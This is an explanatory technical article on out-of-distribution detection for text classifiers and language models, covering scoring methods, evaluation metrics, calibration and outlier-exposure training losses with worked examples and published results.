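# Training language models to detect out-of-distribution text, and combining token and sequence scores

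## What out-of-distribution text is and how detectors are judged

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data. Text of the same kind as the training data is in-distribution (ID). Detection is needed because a model produces an output even when the text is unfamiliar. For example, a program that sorts customer messages into twenty categories will assign a cake recipe to one of them, possibly with high confidence. A detector scores how unusual each text is, so that the system can abstain or refer the text to a person when the score is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) coined the term "OOD detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

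Language models read text in tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. For each token the model computes an embedding, a list of numbers that places the token, in its context, as a point in space. The average of the token embeddings can serve as one embedding for the whole text. A text classifier chooses among $K$ fixed labels, such as "positive" and "negative". It computes one raw number per label, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

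$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

A generative language model, which has no such labels, predicts each token from the ones before it with a softmax over its whole vocabulary. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: $p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

The softmax exponentiates the logits, so small differences between them can become large differences in probability. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, and raising the first logit to 4 raises its label's probability to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute high confidence on strange inputs to the exponential's fast growth. Their classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

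### Two definitions, three cases

What counts as "different from the training data" is less settled than the name suggests, and two working definitions are in use.

Under the density definition, a text $x$ is OOD when $p_{\text{ID}}(x) < \varepsilon$, where $p_{\text{ID}}$ is the distribution that produced the training texts and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) adopts this definition for language models. It comes from anomaly detection, where *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) presents it in terms of regions of high and low density. A common way to set $\varepsilon$ is to make the accepted region contain, say, 95% of the probability. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) describes this rule and, as its title indicates, questions it.

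Under the label definition, a text is out-of-distribution if its true label is not among the training labels, regardless of how probable the text is. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) numbers the training labels from 1 to $K$ and the test labels from 1 to $K+1$, where class $K+1$ contains every text with a new label. The system has to classify texts from the known classes correctly and also identify those from class $K+1$.

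A classifier that has learned to tell praise from complaint on one website may be given a film review from another. The new review is in-distribution by label, since it is still either positive or negative, but it may well be OOD by density, because people on the new site write at another length and in another tone. Published tests treat this case differently. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) counts SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (whole reviews) as OOD to each other. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (Zhou, Liu and Chen, 2021) uses the same two collections but does not treat them as OOD to each other. The average text has about 10 words in SST-2 and 231 in IMDB, in the versions used by *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran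 and colleagues, 2023).

A question from a withheld class is OOD by label but tends not to be clearly OOD by density. Suppose a classifier sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and its training data exclude all questions about places. "Where is the Orinoco?" then belongs to none of the training classes, but it may not be OOD by density because it is short, grammatical and built much like the training questions.

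The third case is an ordinary message with one garbled word, such as "please cnacxl my card". Its label has not changed, so it is in-distribution under the label definition. Under the density definition, the garbled token multiplies the probability of the whole text by a very small factor, which may or may not push it below $\varepsilon$. Long texts have tiny probabilities even without errors, so a clean long message can fall below a fixed $\varepsilon$ while a garbled short one stays above it.

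The first two cases are the standard types of shift. In a semantic shift the text belongs to a class or topic absent from training. In a background shift the class is known, but the style, source or domain differs; Lang and colleagues call this non-semantic shift. Arora and colleagues make the distinction formal by splitting a text's features into a semantic part $\phi_s$, which depends on the label, and a background part $\phi_b$, which does not:

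$$p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b), \qquad p(\phi_s \mid y) \neq p(\phi_s)$$

Their example of background shift is a move from film reviews to book reviews, where "best" and "beautifully" still signal praise but "book" replaces "movie". Their example of semantic shift is a flight-booking assistant that receives a request for meal vouchers. The garbled word fits neither type well. It is closest to a background shift, but it affects only one token.

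If the two parts are also independent of each other, the split has a consequence for detection. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\, p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y),$$

because the background term is the same for every label and cancels. An ideal classifier's confidence therefore cannot react to a pure background shift, while the density of the text can, a pattern that Arora and colleagues largely confirmed on 14 pairs of real datasets.

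Whether a detector *should* react to background shift depends on the task. The image benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" setting in which the ideal system accepts known classes in a new style and flags only new classes. That seems right for a classifier, because if it still labels the new website's reviews correctly, rejecting them discards correct answers. It is a worse guide for generative models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news and gave it CNN articles. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". Here a background shift made the output useless, and a summariser has no class labels that could be used to treat the shift as harmless.

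### Four basic scores

Nobody has access to $p_{\text{ID}}$ or to the true label of a new text, so detectors rely on substitutes. For each score below, higher means more unusual. Papers often use the opposite sign, and sometimes they are inconsistent. For example, Zhou and colleagues state that high scores mean OOD but print their distance score with a minus sign.

The simplest score is one minus the maximum softmax probability, the baseline from Hendrycks and Gimpel:

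$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)$$

Entropy uses the whole set of probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid x)\,\log p(k \mid x)$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ labels are equally likely. With three labels, probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give the same maximum probability as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the entropies are 0.69 and 1.04 (with natural logarithms). This difference may not matter much in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, which equals $\log K - H$, and its detection results correlated highly with those of the maximum probability.

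For a generative model the natural score is the average surprise per token, the length-normalised log-perplexity:

$$s_{\text{PPL}}(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Dividing by the length $T$ removes the penalty on long texts. If every token has probability 0.1, a 10-token text has probability $10^{-10}$ and a 100-token text has probability $10^{-100}$, but both score 2.3. Dividing by $T$ also dilutes the effect of a few unusual tokens. Suppose each token of a clean message contributes 2.0, and a garbled word raises one token's contribution to 12. The average rises to 2.5 in a 20-token message but only to 2.1 in a 100-token message, and ordinary variation between texts could easily hide the smaller increase.

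The Mahalanobis distance works on embeddings. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training embeddings, and for a new text with embedding $z$ take

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(z) = (z - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)$$

The score is strictly the squared Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ expresses distance along each direction in units of the training texts' spread in that direction. With two uncorrelated dimensions, mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre. Their scores are 1 and 16, because training texts often stray that far in the first direction and hardly ever in the second. When labels are available, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean for each class and use the distance to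 the closest one. Ren and colleagues point out that for a Gaussian distribution the score equals the negative log-density up to a constant and a factor of two. It therefore applies the density definition to embeddings instead of words, assuming the embeddings are roughly Gaussian.

None of the four scores directly measures whether a text is OOD. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertainty scores conflate doubt between labels with being OOD, and that distance scores conflate a far-off embedding with being OOD. For example, "hilarious for an hour, unbearable after that" is normal text for a film review, but a good classifier should be unsure how to label it, which raises both softmax scores. Li and colleagues hold that such errors are irreducible for these methods, and that density models have fundamental limits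 of their own. Their criticism is sound, but how much these errors matter in a given application is an empirical question that requires measures of performance.

### AUROC and FPR95

The two most common metrics are AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) text scores higher than a random in-distribution (ID) text. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts, so lower is better.

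Here is an invented example with 20 ID texts and 5 OOD texts. The ID scores, in order, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. To accept 19 of these 20 texts (95%), the threshold must be 0.40.

| OOD score | ID texts scoring lower | Accepted as ID at 0.40? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 8 | yes |
| 0.35 | 18 | yes |
| 0.45 | 19 | no |
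| 0.60 | 19 | no |
| 0.80 | 20 | no |

There are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs of one ID text and one OOD text. The OOD text scores higher in 8 + 18 + 19 + 19 + 20 = 84 of them, so AUROC is 84%. The detector accepts two of the five OOD texts as ID, so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC and FPR95 can also give very different impressions of the same detector on real data. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on IMDB and tested it on texts from unrelated tasks. The maximum-softmax score reached an AUROC of 94.7%, which seems close to solving the problem, but its FPR95 was 40.6%.

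FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable, because papers define the metric in two ways. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) and Zhou and colleagues (who call it FAR95) use the definition above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead fix the share of OOD texts caught and report the share of ID texts that raise a false alarm. Arora and colleagues define FAR95 in this second way. In the invented example, catching at least 95% of the five OOD texts means catching all five, which requires flagging every text that scores 0.07 or higher. That flags 12 of the 20 ID texts, so FPR95 under the second definition is 60%. AUROC is the same under both.

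Neither figure depends on how rare OOD texts are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 incoming messages are OOD and the invented detector runs at its 0.40 threshold. It catches 60 of the 100 but flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 normal messages, so only about one in nine flagged messages is OOD. Some papers therefore also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of OOD texts. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one OOD example for every five ID ones.

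By these measures, the three cases differ in difficulty. For film reviews, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a simple classifier on IMDB and tested it on snippets by professional critics. The maximum-softmax score separated the two sources with an AUROC of 94%, so a real classifier can react to a change of source, even if the idealised derivation implies otherwise. Results for withheld classes were mixed. Their AUROC was 95% with 12 of 52 Reuters news subjects held out, but 75% with 5 of 20 newsgroups held out. Zhou and colleagues got 98.1% with a question classifier when the outliers came from other tasks, but 73.7% when they were questions from one withheld class. No method passed 80% in the withheld-class test. For garbling, Baran and colleagues went much further than one word and filled each headline with random words drawn from its own news category. The best of eight detectors reached 67.6%,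 and the maximum-softmax baseline reached 59.0%.

### Calibration is a separate property

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its share of correct answers. For example, events that the model gives a 70% probability should happen 70% of the time (Desai and Durrett, 2020, *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*). Calibration does not guarantee that a model can detect out-of-distribution text.

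Suppose a flight-booking classifier labels 1,000 ordinary messages with 90% confidence each and gets 900 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on ID text. Then it receives a request for a meal voucher, a class it never saw in training, and labels it "change seat" with 97% confidence. The calibration figure is computed only from ID messages, so nobody could have used it to predict this error.

A detector can also work when its raw scores are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* on tweets. Its average confidence on the tweets was 81%, which on its own seems too high to flag them as unfamiliar. But its confidence on newspaper text was usually higher still, and the AUROC was 80%. A detector only has to put texts in the right order. According to Hofmann and colleagues, the score should ideally preserve the ranking by density, but it need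 not sum to one or even be positive.

Temperature scaling shows the separation exactly. This standard repair for miscalibration, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found surprisingly effective, divides all logits by one constant fitted on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that it leaves accuracy untouched. With two labels it leaves detection untouched as well. If the logits of two texts differ by 3 and by 1, the confidences are 95% and 73%; after division by 2 they are 82% and 62%. The calibration has changed, the order has not, and AUROC depends on nothing else. (With three or more labels the order can shift somewhat.)

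In experiments, better calibration doesn't always come with better OOD detection. Lang and colleagues report that better-calibrated models generally detect OOD text better, and cite work in which larger pretrained models did well at both. This may be because good pretraining helps each separately. The link is weaker when researchers intervene on calibration alone. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), a training term that improved calibration on ID data did not improve OOD detection, while a term aimed at confidence on OOD inputs improved it a great deal. In image experiments, *VOLTA* (2026) reports an AUROC of 80% for its own method and 84% and 86% for two others, which were considerably worse calibrated. Under background shift, good calibration can even make detection harder. Arora and colleagues observe that a well-calibrated classifier that handles a new domain correctly is also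 confident there, so its confidence hardly distinguishes new inputs from old ones. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, accordingly use separate training terms for ID and OOD data.

### What data a method may use

Detection results are comparable only between methods that had access to the same data. In the stricter setting, a method uses only ID text, with or without labels, and OOD texts are used only for testing. All four basic scores work in this setting, and the threshold can be chosen using only held-out ID texts. Zhou and colleagues call this setting "unsupervised" even though their method uses the ID labels. Lang and colleagues avoid the confusion by treating labeled and unlabeled ID data as separate categories.

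In the other setting, the method also gets an outlier set, which is a collection of texts used in training as examples of out-of-distribution text. Outlier exposure uses this setting and trains the model to be uncertain on such texts. Hendrycks and colleagues require that the outlier set be disjoint from the test outliers and that the method not be tuned to those test outliers. Without this condition, the detector would only have to tell two known collections apart. They trained their text classifiers with Wikipedia sentences as outliers and tested them on outliers from other sources.

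Zhou and colleagues object that the space of possible outliers is unbounded, which makes it hard to choose which ones to train on. Hofmann and colleagues add that for some tasks, such as translation from a language with few speakers, a large and varied outlier set may not exist. Their method works with any number of outliers, including none. Methods that create outliers by altering ID texts do not clearly belong to any one setting. Lang and colleagues class them as "OOD data unavailable", which is fair as long as the altering step does not use outside text.

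## Training a classifier to be uncertain on outliers

The four basic scores take a classifier as it is. Another option is to change the training, so that the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the labels when a text is unfamiliar. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed an extra loss term for this purpose. (The same four researchers later introduced the Mahalanobis score with one mean per class.)

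A loss is the quantity that training minimises. For an ordinary classifier it is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is small when the true label $y$ gets a high probability. Lee and colleagues add a penalty on outliers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x'))\big]$$

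The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ labels a probability of $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In this case it equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(U \,\Vert\, p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k - \log K$$

and is zero only when $p$ is uniform.

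In outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues use the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, $-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$. It is larger than the KL divergence by the constant $\log K$, so both penalties change the model in the same way. But Lee and colleagues train a second network to generate outlier images just outside the training data, while Hendrycks and colleagues collect real outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Generated outliers raised the AUROC of the maximum-softmax score from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. They left text out of this comparison because the generator could not produce it reliably.

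### Two penalties with the same minimum

A natural alternative is to maximise the entropy of the model's output on outliers. This means minimising $\log K - H(p)$, which equals $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, U)$, the same divergence with its arguments swapped. Both penalties are zero at the uniform distribution and positive elsewhere, but they grow at different rates. With four classes and natural logarithms:

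| Model's output on an outlier | $\mathrm{KL}(U \Vert p)$ | $\log K - H(p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 1.22 |
| 0.999997, and 0.000001 three times | 8.98 | 1.39 |

For the third row, the first penalty is $-\frac{1}{4}(\ln 0.97 + 3\ln 0.01) - \ln 4 = 3.461 - 1.386 = 2.075$, and the second is $1.386 - 0.168 = 1.218$. $\mathrm{KL}(U \Vert p)$ weights the logarithm of every probability equally, so it grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. The entropy penalty weights each logarithm by its own probability and never exceeds $\log K$.

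The difference matters most for outliers on which the model is very confident. Training adjusts the logits in proportion to the slope of the loss. For the top logit, the slope of $\mathrm{KL}(U \Vert p)$ is $p_1 - 1/K$, which is 0.72 in the third row and 0.75 in the fourth. The slope of the entropy penalty is $p_1(\log p_1 + H)$, which is 0.13 in the third row and only 0.00004 in the fourth. Maximising entropy therefore hardly corrects the worst errors. But it may do less harm if some normal texts end up in the outlier set by mistake, since it hardly changes confident, correct predictions.

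### What the loss asks for at each input

Suppose that data are unlimited and that the model can output any probabilities at any input. The loss then has a separate minimum at each $x$. Let $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of ID texts and training outliers at $x$, and let $p_{\text{ID}}(k \mid x)$ be the true share of label $k$ among the ID texts there. Up to a constant, $x$ contributes

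$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[\, p_{\text{ID}}(x)\, p_{\text{ID}}(k \mid x) + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{K} \Big] \log p(k \mid x)$$

to the loss. Call the bracket $w_k$. The probabilities must sum to one, and under that constraint the minimum is where $w_k / p(k \mid x)$ has the same value for every label. Each probability is then proportional to its $w_k$, and dividing by the sum of the $w_k$ gives

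$$p^*(k \mid x) = s(x)\, p_{\text{ID}}(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - s(x)}{K}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x) + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves that the best output is a mixture of the true label probabilities and the uniform distribution. Here $s(x)$ is the share of ID data at $x$ when outliers count with weight $\lambda$.

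As a result, confidence falls where outliers are dense. With four labels, $\lambda = 1$, and an input whose top label is right 90% of the time, the optimal confidence is 83.5% if ID texts are nine times as dense as outliers. It falls to 57.5% at equal density and to 31.5% if outliers are nine times as dense as ID texts.

The top label stays the same in all three situations, because every label gains the same amount, $(1 - s(x))/K$. With unlimited data, the penalty would not change any predictions on ID text. With limited data, it does affect accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found that fine-tuning with outliers changed the error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%, while training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. Noisy generated outliers can reduce accuracy considerably more.

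Where neither ID texts nor outliers occur, every $w_k$ is zero, so the loss is the same whatever the network outputs. The network's behaviour there depends on how it generalises, and Lee and colleagues saw it generalise both well and badly. When they trained a classifier of house-number digits with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, its FPR95 on photographs of scenes, which it had never seen, fell from 53.7% to 0%. When they trained a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs with the digits as outliers, its FPR95 on digits fell from 86.3% to 0.2%, but on the scenes it rose from 86.0% to 89.5%.

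The location of the outliers matters too, and Lee and colleagues conclude that those close to the ID data are the most useful. They placed two classes of points near the centre of a square 100 units wide and scattered 100 outliers across the whole square. The classifier remained overconfident in areas close to the two classes. When they instead drew the 100 outliers from a central square 40 units wide, the classifier was confident only on the classes themselves, even though most of the outer area contained no outliers.

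Even an optimally trained classifier can have the same confidence on an unfamiliar text as on an ambiguous one. With two labels, its confidence is 50% both on a pure outlier and on a film review that splits readers evenly, whatever the review's $s(x)$. Outlier exposure therefore does not overcome the objection by Li and colleagues that uncertainty scores conflate doubt between labels with being OOD.

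Giving outliers a class of their own avoids this problem in theory. With $\lambda = 1$, the optimal probability of that extra class is $1 - s(x)$, regardless of how ambiguous the label is. In practice, the extra class has not clearly been better. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained image models in exactly the same way with various losses and found that they performed similarly, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that an extra class performed worse than outlier exposure. An extra class is also harder to add to a finished model. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison on photographs of plant diseases, restarts training from general pretrained weights for the extra class, because adding a class disrupts the features the model has learned. For outlier exposure, it continues from the finished classifier with a much lower learning rate.

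### Outlier exposure on text

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on three text classifiers. One sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, one sorted TREC questions into 50 types, and one sorted SST sentences from film reviews into positive and negative. All three were small recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and were common before transformers such as BERT. Each classifier trained for five passes over its data, then for two more with the outlier penalty at $\lambda = 1$. The outliers were sentences from Wikipedia articles in the WikiText-2 corpus that had passed simple quality filters.

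The test outliers came from ten other collections. These included IMDB reviews, restaurant reviews, image captions, the English side of a translation dataset, and web text such as emails and weblogs. For text the paper gives FPR90 instead of FPR95: the share of ID texts that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 90% of the outliers. The averages over the ten collections were:

| Classifier | AUROC before | AUROC after | FPR90 before | FPR90 after |
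|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC questions | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These gains are large, but they date from 2018 and start from a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues got 98.1% on question classification with a pretrained transformer that saw no outliers in training, close to the 99.3% that the recurrent network reached with outliers. The comparison is rough because the test collections differ, but pretraining may now provide much of what outlier exposure added then. The test was also fairly easy, because all ten collections come from different sources than the training text. Zhou and colleagues found detection much harder when the outliers were withheld classes from the same source.

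Some of the gain may be unwelcome. The test counts IMDB reviews as outliers for the SST classifier, although they are also film reviews with the same two labels. In the detailed results, the AUROC on them rose from 54.3% to 85.9%. (The averages of those detailed SST results match a run that used Project Gutenberg books as outliers instead of Wikipedia.) If the classifier should handle any film review, its lower confidence on IMDB is a fault. Li and colleagues found a related problem with images in 2025. Outlier exposure improved detection for most semantic shifts, but the model generalised less well to known classes whose appearance had changed.

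The choice of outliers considerably affected detection. On text, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues preprocessed the outliers to resemble the ID text more closely. Without this step, a network can pick up an easy cue, such as a difference in formatting, and learn little else. More varied outliers also helped, up to a point. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AUPR was 78.5% with outliers from 10 other image classes and 85.1% with 30, and further classes hardly raised it. The number of outliers mattered less, as 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as a larger sample.

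Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration only on images. They mixed equal numbers of ID and OOD images, counted every prediction on an OOD image as wrong, and applied temperature scaling to the models with and without outlier exposure. Outlier exposure reduced the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy from 19.4% to 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 14.7% to 8.2% on CIFAR-100. When half the test set is outliers, lower confidence on them produces such a drop almost automatically. The result does not show that calibration improved on ID data, and the formula for the optimum suggests that it could get worse. In the example with equal densities, the formula gives a confidence of 57.5%, although 90% of the predictions on ID texts at that point are correct.

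### The same penalty at every token

In a generative language model, Hendrycks and colleagues apply the penalty to each next-token prediction on an outlier text $x'$ of length $T'$, with the $V$ entries of the vocabulary in place of the class labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{T'}\sum_{t=1}^{T'} \frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(v \mid x'_{<t})$$

The score is the average negative log-probability per token. If the penalty succeeded completely, the model would assign probability $1/V$ to every token of an outlier, and the score would be $\ln V$ regardless of the text. This score is 9.2 for a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 3.9 for an alphabet of 50 characters.

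They trained one model on words and another on characters, both from the Penn Treebank, which is newspaper text, and used WikiText-2 for the training outliers. The test outliers were the five kinds of web text in the English Web Treebank. Each test sequence had 70 words or 150 characters, and the model's memory was reset before each one, because remembering the preceding text would have made detection much easier. For the word model, the average AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2% and FPR90 fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. The character model improved less, with AUROC rising from 77.5% to 86.3% and FPR90 falling from 99.0% to 89.4%. This may be partly because the character model's score has a lower ceiling.

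This training makes a model predict Wikipedia badly on purpose. That is acceptable for a dedicated detector, but it would be a strange thing to do to a language model that people also want to use for writing. (AP-OOD, which can also learn from outliers, does so when it pools token information into a sequence score.)

### Total variation and confidence control

Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replace the KL term and add a second one. Their method, OECC, minimises

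$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda_1\Big(A_{\text{tr}} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max_k p(k \mid x)\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{x'}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{1}{K} - p(k \mid x')\Big|$$

where $A_{\text{tr}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on its training data after ordinary training. The last term sums over the outliers. For each one, the inner sum is twice the total variation distance between the output and the uniform distribution. For the output (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) it is $0.72 + 3 \times 0.24 = 1.44$.

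An earlier version of the loss penalised only the largest probability. When training lowered it, another label's probability often became the largest, and training then had to lower that one. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore use all $K$ probabilities and argue that the absolute difference pulls each of them towards $1/K$ with equal force. This is true of the probabilities but not of the logits that the network computes. The slope of the loss with respect to the top logit is $2p_1(1 - p_1)$, or 0.058 for the example output, against 0.72 for the KL penalty. As with the entropy penalty, this slope shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident.

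OECC nonetheless did better in their text experiments, which used the same type of recurrent network and the same outlier corpus as Hendrycks and colleagues. AUROC rose from 97.7% to 99.2% on 20 Newsgroups and from 89.3% to 93.8% on SST, and stayed at 99.3% on TREC. On SST, FPR90 fell from 27.3% to 17.9%.

On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, ordinary training reached 75.7% accuracy. Adding only the total variation term reduced this to 71.3%, and adding the confidence term as well raised it to 73.1%. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the remaining drop of 2.6 percentage points insignificant, but it would matter in many applications.

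The confidence term is meant to improve calibration, but none of the evaluation metrics measures calibration error. The term is also a loose substitute for calibration, because it only matches the classifier's average confidence to its accuracy on the training data, which is usually higher than its accuracy on new text. A classifier that gets 99% of its training texts right and 85% of new ones would learn to be about 99% confident.

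### A margin on the energy

The softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps this information, the energy:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

A higher energy means a more unusual input. The energies in the example are −2.4 and −12.4. In one image example, the classifier's confidence was 1.00 on an ID image and 0.99 on an OOD image, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

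The energy works as a score for any trained classifier, but training can widen the gap. Liu and colleagues add this penalty to the cross-entropy, with a weight of 0.1:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

ID inputs incur a penalty when their energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$, and outliers incur one when theirs is below $m_{\text{out}}$. With $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, the ID image above has a penalty of $11.81^2 = 139$ and the OOD image has one of $2.11^2 = 4.5$. (The paper prints the candidate values for the two margins the other way round, which would leave both images without a penalty and create no gap.)

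Bitterwolf and colleagues also derive the optimum of this loss. At the optimum, the energy is a weighted average of the two margins, $s(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1 - s(x))\,m_{\text{out}}$, and the class probabilities are those of an ideal ordinary classifier. The mixed film review can therefore have a normal energy and still get 50% for each label, which is what a good detector needs. However, the confidence on outliers need not fall, so a system that reads only the softmax output gains nothing from this training.

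Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 3.3% for their loss and 8.5% for outlier exposure, and on CIFAR-100 of 47.6% and 58.1%. Classification error stayed close to that of the original model on both datasets. Since Bitterwolf and colleagues found hardly any difference under identical training, the advantage may come more from training details than from the loss. Liu and colleagues tested only images and did not measure calibration. In theory, the loss should not affect calibration on ID data, but only at the ideal solution.

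### Outliers made from the training texts' own embeddings

Kong and colleagues need no outlier corpus. They fine-tune BERT, a transformer pretrained on a large body of text, and create artificial examples by shifting the embeddings that go into it. Real texts occupy only a small part of the embedding space, which they call the data manifold, and their loss has one term for points on it and one for points off it:

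$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda_{\text{on}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{on}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(y' \,\Vert\, p(\cdot \mid x'))\big] - \lambda_{\text{off}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{off}}\big[H(p(\cdot \mid x''))\big]$$

An on-manifold example $x'$ is a training text shifted by at most 0.0001 in each coordinate, in the direction that brings its features closer to those of another training text. Its target $y'$ is 90% the label of the original text and 10% the label of the other. Training on these examples discourages jumps in confidence between neighbouring texts.

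An off-manifold example $x''$ gets a shift ten times as large, in the direction that raises the classification loss, because earlier research found that this direction points away from real data. The model is trained to maximise the entropy of its output on $x''$. When the shift was too small, the artificial outliers lay among real texts and the model became underconfident on ID data, as the formula for the optimum predicts for regions where both are dense. Too large a shift made OOD detection worse.

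This method's results, unlike those above, include calibration on ID text. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The detection score is F1 averaged over confidence thresholds from 0 to 0.5. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are outliers with the share of outliers that are flagged. Values in the table are percentages, and "scaled" means BERT after temperature scaling.

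| Training text | OOD text | ECE: BERT / scaled / Kong | Detection: BERT / scaled / Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 newsgroups | film reviews | 11.6 / 8.2 / 4.4 | 21.7 / 32.6 / 63.9 |
| 15 newsgroups | the other 5 | 9.2 / 4.4 / 3.7 | 2.7 / 6.6 / 9.7 |
| 134 fields of science | news | 6.7 / 4.4 / 3.0 | 49.8 / 53.3 / 71.1 |
| 100 fields of science | the other 34 | 6.8 / 3.6 / 3.2 | 23.1 / 28.1 / 35.6 |
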